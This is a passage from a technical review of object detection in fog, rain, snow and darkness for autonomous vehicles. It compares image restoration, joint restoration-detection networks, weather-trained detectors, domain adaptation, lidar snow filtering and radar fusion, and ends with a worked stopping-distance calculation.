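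Zhao and colleagues measured both ends of this range with LR-YOLO, their detector that learns to restore during training. Training it on restoration alone gave a PSNR of 23.7 on simulated haze, and adding the detection loss lowered this to 22.7. On RTTS, the collection of real hazy photographs, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 increased the mAP from 50.1 to 52.8. The mAP hardly changed at higher values, reaching 53.2 for $\lambda = 10$ and 53.1 for $\lambda = 20$.

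The weight seems to matter much more for the earlier joint model in *TogetherNet* (2022). That model scored 61.6 on RTTS with weights of 0.2 for detection and 0.8 for restoration ($\lambda = 4$), but 57.7 with both weights at 0.5 and 53.8 with both at 1. The last two settings both have $\lambda = 1$, so the four-point difference between them must come from the size of the training steps or from chance, and the other differences in the sweep could too. The developers also chose the weights on RTTS, the same images they used for their main result, so the 61.6 is probably somewhat too high.

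### Filters that adjust to each image

Image-Adaptive YOLO (IA-YOLO), a 2022 design, limits restoration to adjusting a handful of settings on ordinary filters, such as fog removal, contrast and sharpness. A small network predicts the settings from each image, and a YOLO detector then runs on the filtered image. Training uses the detection errors to adjust both the detector and the small network.

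This works only if the software can calculate how each setting affects the pixels. Gamma correction, for example, turns a pixel value $x$ into $x^\gamma$, which changes with $\gamma$ at a rate of $x^\gamma \ln x$. At $x = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, raising $\gamma$ by 0.1 darkens the pixel by about 0.03. If darker pixels would lower the detection loss, the small network learns to predict a higher $\gamma$ for such images.

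*D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (Chu, 2024) reports that IA-YOLO uses the detection loss alone, so $\lambda$ is zero. The filtered images reflected this when Zhao and colleagues put IA-YOLO's filters in front of YOLOv8. In simulated haze, their PSNR was only 13.1, compared with 25.4 for the dehazer ConvIR. Yet the mAP was nearly the same, at 80.6 with the filters and 80.5 with ConvIR.

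IA-YOLO adjusts only a few settings for the whole image, so it cannot erase one pedestrian and leave the rest of the street intact. This makes the design fairly safe, but it also prevents IA-YOLO from removing individual rain streaks. It still equalled ConvIR in simulated rain, where both scored 79.9, probably because its detector had trained on rainy images and had learned to detect objects despite the streaks.

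### Two branches on one network

In the second family of designs, restoration and detection share their early layers. An early example, DS-Net (2021), combines a recovery network with a detection network. The later TogetherNet passes the foggy image through the first part of YOLOX-s, a small YOLO detector, and sends the resulting features to two branches. One branch draws boxes around objects, and the other rebuilds the clear image. Training uses the errors from both branches to adjust the shared layers.

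TogetherNet uses its restoration branch only during training, so the detector does not receive a restored image when the system runs. *TogetherNet* reports that accuracy fell sharply when the detector was given restored images. The paper suggests that restoration may have weakened some features and created a new domain shift.

Their ablation tests, which add or remove one component at a time, suggest that the restoration branch helps detection. On real haze, adding the branch to plain YOLOX-s raised the mAP from 51.2 to 56.1, and removing it from the full model lowered the mAP from 61.6 to 55.0. All these versions trained on the same foggy images, but the restoration branch also learned from the clear originals, which the plain detector had not seen. A stricter test would have trained the plain detector on both the foggy and the clear images.

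Chu's D-YOLO works on features instead of images. During training, a second network extracts features from the clear version of each foggy image, and an adapter learns to make the foggy features resemble the clear ones. The detector then combines the adapted features with the original foggy ones. After training, D-YOLO needs only the foggy image.

Plain YOLOv8 trained on fog scored 38.1 on real haze. Adding the adapter and the clear-image network raised this only to 38.9. Keeping the original foggy features alongside the adapted ones raised it to 41.7, and a better way of combining them raised it to 43.0. Some of the gain may come from the extra branch, which makes the network larger. The result still fits the data processing inequality, since a detector that keeps the original features cannot lose information through restoration.

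Another choice is how many layers restoration and detection share. In LR-YOLO, sharing the first three stages worked best, scoring 53.2 on real haze, compared with 51.9 for two stages and 52.8 for four. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop at four stages to interference between the two tasks in the deeper layers.

### TogetherNet in simulated rain

The most useful test of TogetherNet for rain compares four options on RainCityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated rain. The table gives the mAP and the average precision for each class. The derainer in the second row is Syn2Real.

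| Method | mAP | People | Bicycles | Cars | Motorbikes | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-s trained on clear images | 23.3 | 23.0 | 15.1 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Deraining, then the same detector | 23.8 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 62.2 | 2.0 | 24.6 |
| YOLOX-s trained on rainy images | 25.4 | 21.9 | 30.4 | 52.4 | 1.3 | 21.2 |
| TogetherNet | 28.4 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 64.4 | 12.9 | 25.3 |

Deraining the images added 0.6 points to the detector trained on clear images, while training the detector on rainy images added 2.2. TogetherNet added 5.2, so training on rain achieved about two fifths of that gain without any restoration.

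The remaining 3.0 points are not strong evidence either, because more than three quarters of them come from motorbikes, which were hard for every method to detect. On the other four classes, TogetherNet scores an average of only 0.9 points higher than the rain-trained detector. It did worse on people than either version of the plain detector, and for a car, detecting people matters more than the overall score.

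The test set's 450 images show only 45 scenes, each with ten versions of the rain, so one unusual street can shift the scores considerably. Training on rain also lowered the plain detector's score for cars by 12 points, which is hard to explain unless results varied a lot between training runs or that detector was poorly trained. TogetherNet adds more to YOLOX-s than the restoration branch, and its paper tests the separate effects of these additions only in haze.

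### Restorers that learn from a detector's features

Another option is to keep the restorer separate but judge its output by what the detector computes from it. If $F(x)$ stands for the detector's internal features for image $x$, the restorer minimises

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert F(\hat x) - F(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat x$ is the restored image, $x$ the clear one, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. In the simplest version the detector is frozen, meaning that its internal numbers do not change. Training then needs pairs of clear and degraded images but no boxes. A small pixel error that changes the features a lot counts heavily, and a large one that barely affects them counts little.

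The strongest recent versions use diffusion models. These networks learn to make pictures by removing random noise in many small steps, which gives them a detailed prior about what objects look like. The randomness is a drawback for restoration because the same damaged image can be restored differently on different runs. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows a damaged photograph of a cat in which an earlier program, EDTR, recovered the mouth and whiskers on one run and produced something like a dog's nose on another.

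The restoration program NOLA-IR passes the damaged image through the diffusion model once, without adding random noise. The same image therefore always gives the same result, including any mistakes. NOLA-IR adapts the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of corrections to them.

Training alternates between updating the restorer and updating the detector, with the other network held fixed. The feature loss averages over this changing detector and a frozen one trained only on clear images.

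Kim and Lee tested the method on everyday photographs with simulated damage such as blur and noise, but not weather effects. They used a small Faster R-CNN as the detector, and the table shows its mAP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds.

| Images | Diffusion model | Trained for the detector | mAP | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored by SwinIR | No | No | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Restored by DiffBIR | Yes | No | 22.8 | 18.1 |
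| Restored by SR4IR | No | Yes | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Restored by EDTR | Yes | Yes | 30.2 | 19.1 |
| Restored by NOLA-IR | Yes | Yes | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Clear originals | – | – | 37.1 | – |

Neither using a diffusion model nor training for the detector helped much alone, but programs that combined them came much closer to the detection scores of the clear originals. EDTR and NOLA-IR did so even though their images had a lower PSNR than the untouched damaged photographs, which measured 20.1. But training for the detector does not guarantee improvement. TDSR, an older program that learns directly from detection errors, scored only 13.1.

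The comparison lacks its most important baseline, a working detector trained on the damaged images. Kim and Lee tried to train one, but the training failed and the score was zero. Unlike the detectors for restored images, it did not start from a detector already trained on clear photographs. With that start, it might have worked, and Kim and Lee could then have measured how much restoration helped.

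Making images look good to people can conflict with making them useful to a detector. Kim and Lee found that simply training a restorer for realistic appearance lowered accuracy, so they added a penalty for changing the features that the detector uses. *UniRestore* (2025) instead adds a module that combines a diffusion model's features with restored image features to suit various tasks, so one restorer can serve both people and other programs.

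### Giving both sides the same weather data

The gain of a joint model over a detector trained on clear images has two parts:

$$A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{clear}} = \big[A_{\text{weather}} - A_{\text{clear}}\big] + \big[A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{weather}}\big].$$

$A_{\text{weather}}$ is the plain detector's accuracy after training on the same bad-weather images as the joint model. The first bracket is the benefit of that training, and only the second can be due to restoration. The figures needed to calculate both brackets are available for three of the joint models. In the LR-YOLO rows, the first score apparently comes from a detector trained on clear images.

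| Model and test | Clear-trained | Weather-trained | Joint | Gain from weather training | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TogetherNet, simulated rain | 23.3 | 25.4 | 28.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| TogetherNet, real haze | 50.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| D-YOLO, simulated rain | 18.6 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| D-YOLO, real haze | 36.7 | 38.1 | 43.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| LR-YOLO, real haze | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
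| LR-YOLO, real darkness | 50.0 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

A gain remains in every row, so weather training does not explain all of the improvement. That gain also includes the effect of any other improvements to the network. In real haze, for example, TogetherNet without its restoration branch already scored 3.7 points higher than plain YOLOX-s.

Designs that still clean the image before detection do much worse in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues report results for two methods that use the detector's errors to train a separate restorer. The first fine-tunes the restorer on target images altered to suit the detector, and the second trains the restorer and detector in turn. With YOLOv8 in real haze, the first scored 49.5 and the second 50.1, against 49.3 for the plain detector trained on haze. IA-YOLO's filters scored 47.7, and GDIP, a later design that learns how to mix several filters,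 scored 50.3.

In real darkness, all four methods scored below the plain detector trained on dark images, which reached 51.6. The two trained restorers scored 49.5 each, IA-YOLO 49.6 and GDIP 51.2. The pattern was the same with YOLOv10, where the differences ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points in haze and all four methods scored lower in darkness. Compared with the detector that had apparently seen only clear images, all four had improved results in haze, by 2.4 to 5.0 points for YOLOv8.

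The models that clearly outperform a detector trained on bad-weather images are therefore the ones that use restoration to shape the detector's features, without making it rely on a cleaned image. This conclusion is tentative, because all three models were tested by their own developers and nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated about 660 driving scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. They found that training the detector on fog worked better than dehazing the images before detection. A joint model that beats only a dehazing pipeline may therefore be worse than a plain detector trained on fog, which is another reason to insist on the weather-trained baseline. Their labels cover vehicles but not pedestrians.

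A comparison can also be unfair because the detectors differ. On real haze, IA-YOLO scored 35.7 in *TogetherNet*, which tested it in its original form, but 47.7 with YOLOv8 behind its filters. Most of its apparent deficit against TogetherNet may therefore come from its older detector. *UniDet-D* (2025) reports that its joint model beat YOLOX-s in rain, snow, fog and darkness, and also in sandstorms and mixed rain and fog, two conditions absent from its training. That is encouraging for dust, but how much of the gain comes from restoration depends on what YOLOX-s was trained on.

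### What joint training costs

A joint model may lose accuracy in clear weather, particularly if its detector trains only on degraded images. The fog-trained drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues, which uses no restoration, lost about 5 points in clear weather. TogetherNet and D-YOLO were tested only in fog and rain, so their results do not rule out such a loss. Zhao and colleagues report no loss on clean images for LR-YOLO. One precaution is to train the detector on clear images as well, as Kim and Lee do by using them for half of each batch.

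The restorer may also suit only the detector it was trained with. In real haze, IA-YOLO's filters raised YOLOv8's score by 2.4 points but lowered Faster R-CNN's by 1.9. Even *TaskGuard*, which leaves both networks unchanged and only decides whether to accept each restored image, reports that its safety benefit transferred only partly to other detectors. A manufacturer that replaces its detector may have to retrain the restorer and repeat the tests, so joint training loses one of the main advantages of cleaning images before detection.

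Most joint designs need a clear version of every degraded training image, so in practice they train on simulated weather. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), a study of detection from drones, lists this reliance on synthetic data and the extra computation as weaknesses of joint training. Even LR-YOLO did far worse in real haze than in simulated haze. IA-YOLO doesn't need the clear versions because it has no restoration loss, but it still needs labelled boxes on images of bad weather. *C2FXNet* (2026) also cites the difficulty of balancing the losses, which in practice means training the model several times to find a good $\lambda$.

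Computing time depends mainly on whether restoration runs during detection. On a 550 × 400 pixel image, plain YOLOX-s took 18 milliseconds. TogetherNet took 31 even with its restoration branch switched off, because its other additions also take time. IA-YOLO took 39 milliseconds, and the pipeline with AOD-Net took 121. Diffusion models are slower. NOLA-IR takes 0.22 seconds per image, far less than DiffBIR's 4.8 seconds, but it still processes fewer than five images per second.

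## Training on bad weather and adding other sensors

The last claim in the argument for restoring images is that restoration improves detection more than the alternatives do. Engineers can instead leave the camera image as it is and either train the detector on bad weather or add a sensor that works better in it, such as lidar or radar. In a test on real fog, rain and snow, most restoration programs lowered accuracy, while the better kinds of weather training raised it slightly without lowering it in clear weather. Lidar and radar supply information that a camera lacks, but snow adds false points to lidar measurements, which raises the similar question of whether filtering them out improves detection.

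### Real, simulated and translated weather

Real photographs taken in bad weather capture all of its effects on a street scene, but few of them are labelled. Simulation avoids this shortage by adding weather effects to labelled photographs taken in clear weather, whose bounding boxes remain valid. However, the detector then learns only the effects that the simulation includes.

Image translation learns the effects from examples. CycleGAN, a common method, needs a set of clear photographs and a set of rainy ones, which can show different streets. A network $G$ makes clear images look rainy, and a network $F$ makes rainy images look clear. Two more networks try to tell the results from real photographs, which pushes $G$ and $F$ towards realistic pictures. To keep the street itself in place, training also penalises any change after a round trip:

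$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is a clear image and $y$ a rainy one. If $G$ painted over a car, $F$ would have trouble putting it back. $G$ can still distort the car, however, provided that $F$ learns to undo the distortion.

Style transfer adjusts the pixels of one picture at a time until a network's features match the content of a clear photograph and the textures of a rainy one. A general image editor can also add bad weather to clear pictures. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* did this with driving images, and reports that training on the edited images made Faster R-CNN and YOLOv10 more robust.

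All these methods reuse the bounding boxes from the clear photograph. If the translation erases a pedestrian, the box remains, and the detector learns to report a person on an empty road.

### Weather training compared with restoration

*Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers trained five versions of a large YOLOv5 model to find vehicles and people in images from BDD100K. One version learned only from clear and overcast scenes and some with no weather label. The other four also learned from bad-weather images, which were real, simulated with formulas, translated by CycleGAN or made by style transfer, depending on the version. For each synthetic set, the researchers altered 1,500 clear photographs, checked the bounding boxes by hand and kept about 1,000 images for each kind of weather.

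They tested every version on the real fog, rain and snow of DAWN, and on clear images from the online school Udacity. They also cleaned the DAWN images with 17 restoration programs and ran the detector trained on clear images on the results. Four of the programs remove snow, so this experiment includes the test on real snow that the desnowing studies left out. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Method | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Mean of fog, rain and snow |
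|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear training only | 47.4 | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| With real bad weather | 48.2 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| With simulated weather | 47.6 | 50.2 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| With CycleGAN weather | 47.8 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| With style transfer | 47.6 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Clear training, best restoration program | – | 50.8 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 48.6 |
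| Clear training, median restoration program | – | 48.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 46.7 |

Fifteen of the 17 restoration programs lowered the score, including all seven derainers. The exceptions were the dehazer FFA-Net, which added 0.2 points, and an older snow filter, which added 0.5. The row for the best program makes restoration look better than it is, because the best program for each kind of weather was chosen after the test. Even so, training with real weather or style transfer had a higher mean score.

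Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on real weather works best and restoration works worst, but their evidence is better for the claim about restoration. Training on real weather gave the highest score in snow, but in rain it did worse than no weather training, and style transfer had a higher mean score than real weather.

The differences between training sets may also be partly chance. The researchers trained the detector again on each of the five sets with extra changes to the images, such as colour shifts, blurring and blending two pictures together. The version that had seen no bad weather then averaged 50.4, higher than any row in the table, while style transfer reached 51.0 and real weather 50.2. But each change had only a 1% chance of being applied to an image. That seems too few altered images to add nearly two points, so some of the gain probably comes from ordinary variation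 between training runs. The restoration results don't have this problem, because all 17 programs were tested with the same trained detector.

The derainer SPANet looks much better if the aim is to miss fewer objects. It raised recall in rain from 73.5% to 80.1% with no loss of precision, although mAP fell by half a point. The mAP here almost certainly averages over strict IoU cut-offs, because it is below precision times recall, about 61%, and mAP at the looser cut-off could hardly be that low. SPANet therefore seems to have helped the detector find more objects but made its boxes fit less tightly. Style transfer reached 83.0% recall on the same images at nearly the same precision, so training on bad weather still did at least as well.

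None of the weather-trained versions lost accuracy on clear images, probably because the synthetic images were a small addition to tens of thousands of ordinary ones. The fog-trained drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues did lose about five points on clear images, but half of its training images were foggy.

More recent comparisons mostly concern fog. Pouladi and colleagues found that training on foggy images was more reliable than restoration for detecting drones. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* reports that the choice of dehazer mattered less once the detector had trained on dehazed images.

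### Domain adaptation

Training a detector on bad-weather images usually requires labeled bounding boxes on those images, but domain adaptation needs boxes only on the clear ones. Domain adaptation is meant to make the detector's internal features similar in both kinds of weather, so that what the detector learned from clear images still applies in bad weather.

The usual method adds a small classifier that reads the features $f$ and estimates the probability $p(f)$ that they came from a rainy image. Its loss is

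$$L_{\text{weather}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rain}}[\ln p(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}[\ln(1 - p(f))].$$

The classifier learns to minimise $L_{\text{weather}}$. The layers that compute the features learn to minimise $L_{\text{detection}} - \lambda L_{\text{weather}}$, which favours features that improve object detection but increase the classifier's error.

A gradient reversal layer, placed between the feature layers and the classifier, lets ordinary training software do both at once. The layer leaves the features unchanged when an image passes through the network. When the software works backwards to correct the network, the layer multiplies the classifier's correction by $-\lambda$.

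Suppose a rainy image gives one feature $f$ the value 0.7, and the classifier, using $p = 1/(1 + e^{-2f})$, assigns an 80% probability to rain. An ordinary training step might raise the feature to 0.9 and the probability to 86%. After the reversal, with $\lambda = 1$, the same step lowers the feature to 0.5 and the probability to 73%. For clear images, the reversed step raises the feature. If training succeeds, the features from rainy and clear images overlap, and the classifier does no better than chance.

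Making the features match can cause errors when rainy streets contain different things from dry ones. Suppose 10% of image patches contain a pedestrian on clear days but only 5% do in rain. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the detector reports pedestrians in the same share $q$ of patches. Its error rate is then at least $|q - 0.10|$ in clear weather and at least $|q - 0.05|$ in rain. For any shares $p_c$ and $p_r$,

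$$e_{\text{clear}} + e_{\text{rain}} \ge |p_c - p_r|.$$

A detector that made no mistakes on clear days would report twice the actual number of pedestrians in rain. Real features never match exactly, and a small $\lambda$ limits the damage, but matching features more closely does not always improve detection.

This may be one reason results vary. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* notes in its review of earlier work that domain adaptation often works better than restoring the image first, but is less consistent than training directly on bad weather. In the 2020 rain experiment, adaptation added only 0.24 points.

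### What weather does to lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Each reflection, or return, becomes a point in space, and a 3D detector draws boxes around objects in the resulting point cloud. The strength of a return from distance $R$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2},$$

where $\rho$ is how well the object reflects the laser and $\alpha$ grows with the density of the fog. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre, as in the earlier camera examples, a pulse keeps only 14% of its light on the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and 2% at 100 metres. If a return is too weak for the sensor to register, the point is missing.

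Flakes and droplets also reflect the laser and create false points. Returns weaken with distance by the $1/R^2$ factor, so a snowflake a few metres away can produce a stronger return than a car at 50 metres. Losing points matters most for small, distant objects. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically puts about 14 points on a pedestrian at 50 metres, but only three or four at 100 metres.

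Even so, 3D detection can improve as snow gets heavier. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) investigates this result in WADS-3D and CADC, two collections of lidar recordings from snowy roads. Falling snow acted as noise, but objects returned many more points in heavier snowfall, probably because snow had settled on them and made them bigger. The extra points greatly reduced missed detections, which outweighed the noise. As with rainy photographs, recordings sorted by weather differ in more than the weather, and a simulation that adds only falling snow misses this effect.

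### Radar and short-wave infrared

Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, roughly 400 times the diameter of a large fog droplet, so fog hardly scatters them. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the radar signal somewhat. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the reflected wave.

Radar's weakness is a lack of detail. An antenna of width $D$ can separate directions about $\lambda/D$ radians apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a 10-centimetre antenna, that is about 2 degrees, or 4 metres at 100 metres away, which is wider than a car.

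In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on K-Radar, a collection of road recordings with both lidar and radar. They counted a box as a hit if its IoU was at least 0.5, and scored boxes both as seen from above and in full 3D. From above, RTNH, which uses only radar, scored 35.6 in normal weather and 31.6 in heavy snow. L4DR, which combines radar with lidar, fell from 68.3 to 31.7, so by this measure its lidar no longer gave it an advantage in heavy snow.

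Radar did much worse in 3D than in bird's-eye view. In fog, the radar-only RTNH scored 72.4 in bird's-eye view but only 10.4 in 3D, probably because radar measures height poorly. In heavy snow, RTNH scored 11.1 in 3D and L4DR, which also uses lidar, scored 21.9, so lidar was still useful there.

Short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras record light with wavelengths of about 1 to 2.5 micrometres, just beyond what people can see. They should have an advantage over visible-light cameras in haze, because haze particles are smaller than these wavelengths. Fog droplets are generally larger, so they scatter SWIR light about as strongly as visible light, and a large gain is less likely.

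In one test, short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras gave at best a small gain in fog. In *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues compared a visible-light camera with two SWIR cameras in a French test chamber with controlled fog and rain. The scene contained one parked car and one person, and the detector, YOLOv8, was not retrained on SWIR images. In 87 foggy images, YOLOv8 found 103 of the 174 objects with the visible camera, 101 with one SWIR camera and 110 with the other. In rain, it found all 250 objects with the visible camera, but only 244 and 192 with the SWIR cameras.

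The SWIR cameras kept working longer as the fog thickened, although the totals only partly reflect this. However, the comparison favored them because the researchers stretched the contrast of the SWIR images but not of the visible ones. This simple adjustment raised the better SWIR camera's total in fog from 78 to 110, a far bigger difference than the choice of camera made. Stretching the contrast might have helped the visible images too. A detector trained on SWIR images might also do better, so the test is limited evidence of how useful SWIR could become.

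### Filtering snow out of a point cloud

Snow filters work because snowflakes produce scattered lidar points, while solid surfaces produce clusters. DROR, a widely used filter, draws a sphere around each point and deletes the point if too few others lie inside. The sphere is larger for points farther from the sensor, where lidar points are more spread out. DSOR instead deletes a point if its average distance to its neighbours is too large, and this limit also increases with distance from the sensor.

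These rules can delete real objects. With one published setting, DROR keeps a point only if at least two others are nearby. If a distant pedestrian returns only two points and nothing else is close by, DROR deletes both.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested both filters in real weather, using the CoInfra dataset recorded with roadside lidars. In cooperative perception, several vehicles or roadside units share their measurements, so that one can detect what another cannot. The detector, V2X-ViT, combined data from two of the lidars. The table gives average precision for cars seen from above, at a strict IoU of 0.7.

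| Processing | Rain | Snow | Freezing rain | All three | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.8 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| DROR | 37.4 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 22.1 | – |
| DSOR | 20.6 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 14.1 |

Both filters lowered accuracy in all three kinds of bad weather, including the snow they were designed for. DSOR also halved the score in clear weather. Of the 230 cars the detector found in bad weather without a filter, it found only 80 after DSOR. False alarms fell from 447 to 257, but that does not make up for so many missed cars.

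Ma and colleagues used the filters with their published settings and did not retrain the detector on filtered data. Better settings or retraining might reduce the harm, just as training a detector on derained images might.

Filtering worked much better in simulation. The researchers trained their own filter on simulated fog and snow, where the software records which points are false. It raised the average precision of three detectors by 5.8 to 13.2 points. In a smaller test in simulated fog, the score was 22.9 without a filter, 23.7 with DROR and 27.4 with the trained filter. Deleting exactly the false points the simulator had added to the shared data gave 28.4. As with images, a program trained on the same kind of simulated weather helps, while a general one can do harm on real weather. The trained filter also raised the processing time from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds.

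A filter can mislabel very few points and still erase objects. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) describes a network that filters and detects at the same time. On its snow data, the network correctly labelled 99.7% of the false points and 99.94% of the real ones. At that rate, it would mislabel 60 points in a cloud of 100,000 real ones, enough to erase four pedestrians with 14 points each if the errors fell on them. This accuracy score has the same weakness as PSNR because it counts every point equally.

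Training the detector may again be the better choice. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) found that denoising point clouds did not significantly improve detection in difficult conditions, and that training a detector to handle noise helped more. However, the noise in that experiment came from the sensor, not from snow, and the denoisers had been trained to reconstruct surfaces rather than to help a detector.

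### Aligning lidar with radar

Training on bad weather may not prepare a detector for storms that differ from those in the training set. Li, Geng and colleagues addressed this problem in July 2026 with DCDA, a program that uses radar to repair a detector's lidar features. It works on a grid of features laid out like a map. It adds a little random noise to the lidar features, then removes the noise in three steps, using the radar features as a guide. The detector then combines the repaired features with the radar data as usual.

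Training does not need matched clear and snowy recordings. It minimises

$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{det}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ penalises changes to the original lidar features, and its weight gradually falls towards zero. $L_{\text{det}}$ penalises the errors that a detector trained only in normal weather makes on the repaired features. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when a weather classifier identifies the repaired features as not coming from normal weather. This classifier is trained beforehand and then kept fixed, unlike the one behind a gradient reversal layer. DCDA could therefore learn to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}$ without making the features resemble those from normal weather, which is one reason to include the detection penalty as well.

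The researchers trained the detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on types of weather that were not in the training data. The table gives the 3D average precision for cars.

| Detector | Fog | Light snow | Heavy snow | Overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | 36.7 | 29.6 | 21.9 | 49.9 |
| DCDA | 41.9 | 35.1 | 26.3 | 65.7 |

The average gain was 7.7 points, but more than half of it came from overcast skies, which should barely affect lidar. The gains in fog and snow were 4 to 5 points each. In another experiment, the detectors were trained on normal weather and light snow, then tested on heavy snow, where DCDA scored 25.6 and L4DR scored 16.6. In normal weather, DCDA scored slightly lower than L4DR, at 50.0 against 51.2.

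Turning DCDA off in the same system lowered the bird's-eye-view score in unseen weather from 72.7 to 66.0 and left the score in normal weather unchanged. It also cut processing time from 71 to 30 milliseconds. The researchers therefore use the weather classifier to skip the repair in normal weather, which reduced the average time to 60 milliseconds but lost some of the gain in score. DCDA helped less in the most severe simulated weather, and L4DR had a higher bird's-eye-view score in heavy simulated snow. DCDA has little to repair when the lidar has recorded almost nothing of an object. The test covered only cars, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

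### Where a lost detection arises

Lidar detectors can also miss a car even when the points on it have not changed. Ma and colleagues showed this in October 2026 by deleting only points outside the boxes that mark objects. They chose points in the directions where the lidars had lost most of their returns in bad weather.

V2X-ViT correctly detected 326 cars in the CoInfra test recordings before the deletion, but missed 72 of them afterwards. Deleting the same number of points at random made it miss only 10 to 18, so the pattern of deletion mattered as well as the number of points. In 47 of the 72 cases, one lidar alone could not detect the car even before the deletion, so the detector had lost the benefit of combining two lidars.

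V2X-ViT divides the ground into cells and computes a list of features for each cell, separately for each lidar, before combining the features from the two lidars. The researchers then replaced the features in the cells around the objects with their values from before the deletion, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered 71 of the 72 lost detections and lost none of the 254 that had survived. Restoring regions of the same size in three other positions recovered none. On average, the restored cells covered only 0.4% of the grid.

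In these cases, the loss arose between the raw points and the step that combines the two lidars. The sensors had measured the cars as before, but a cell's features also depend on the cells around it, so the missing surroundings changed how the network represented the car. The later layers still worked, since they detected the car when given its old features. This could also explain part of the harm from snow filters, which may cause a miss by removing points near a car even if they keep all the points on it.

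The intervention can diagnose misses but cannot prevent them on the road, because it needs the features from before the damage. It also leaves out much of what real weather does, such as adding false points and weakening the returns from the car itself, so the figure of 71 out of 72 does not mean that nearly all misses in bad weather arise this way. In simulation, the deletion caused only eight misses. Restoring the cells around objects recovered seven of them, but restoring all the other cells recovered four, so the surroundings can evidently affect detection in more than one way.

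Real misses were harder to recover. In rain, snow and freezing rain, V2X-ViT missed 432 cars. It had produced accurate boxes for 117 of them but rejected those boxes, usually because their confidence was too low, and it had no accurate box for the other 315. The proportions were almost the same in clear weather, so rejecting good boxes is a general fault of the detector.

The researchers' remedy, AWCR, re-ranks the boxes using the lidar points in and around them, and can also adjust a box slightly. They compared it with training the whole detector further on clear and bad-weather recordings. RCP-Mix and Robo3D-DIT are two training methods meant to make detectors more robust. Robo3D-DIT also trains on point clouds with 40% of the points removed. The first two columns of numbers give average precision for cars.

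| Method | Bad weather | Clear | Still found, of the original 230 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 25.7 | 26.9 | 230 |
| AWCR | 30.0 | 30.9 | 227 |
| Ordinary further training | 25.2 | 41.3 | 152 |
| RCP-Mix | 27.6 | 44.3 | 173 |
| Robo3D-DIT | 29.1 | 40.1 | 186 |

Further training greatly improved the score in clear weather, so here too it did not make detection worse on clear days. In bad weather, ordinary training did not help, but Robo3D-DIT scored within a point of AWCR. It also found more cars in total, 264 against 246, with fewer false alarms. But it missed 44 cars that the original detector had found, while AWCR missed only three of them.

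## What missed detections mean for vehicle safety

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may find him in the next. The danger from a miss depends on the pedestrian's distance, the vehicle's speed and how long the detector takes to find him. An mAP score doesn't reflect any of these factors, because it averages over thresholds and classes, and combines results for near and distant objects.

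mAP also penalises errors that are mostly harmless on the road, such as labelling a truck as a car or drawing a box slightly too wide. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* groups all vehicles into one class because a car brakes for a truck whichever class the detector assigns.

### The distance a car needs to stop

A car at speed $v$ that takes $t_r$ seconds to respond and then brakes at a deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

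$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that responds in one second covers 13.9 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², a plausible value for a wet road, takes another 24.1 metres, so the car needs 38 metres to stop. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 35 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

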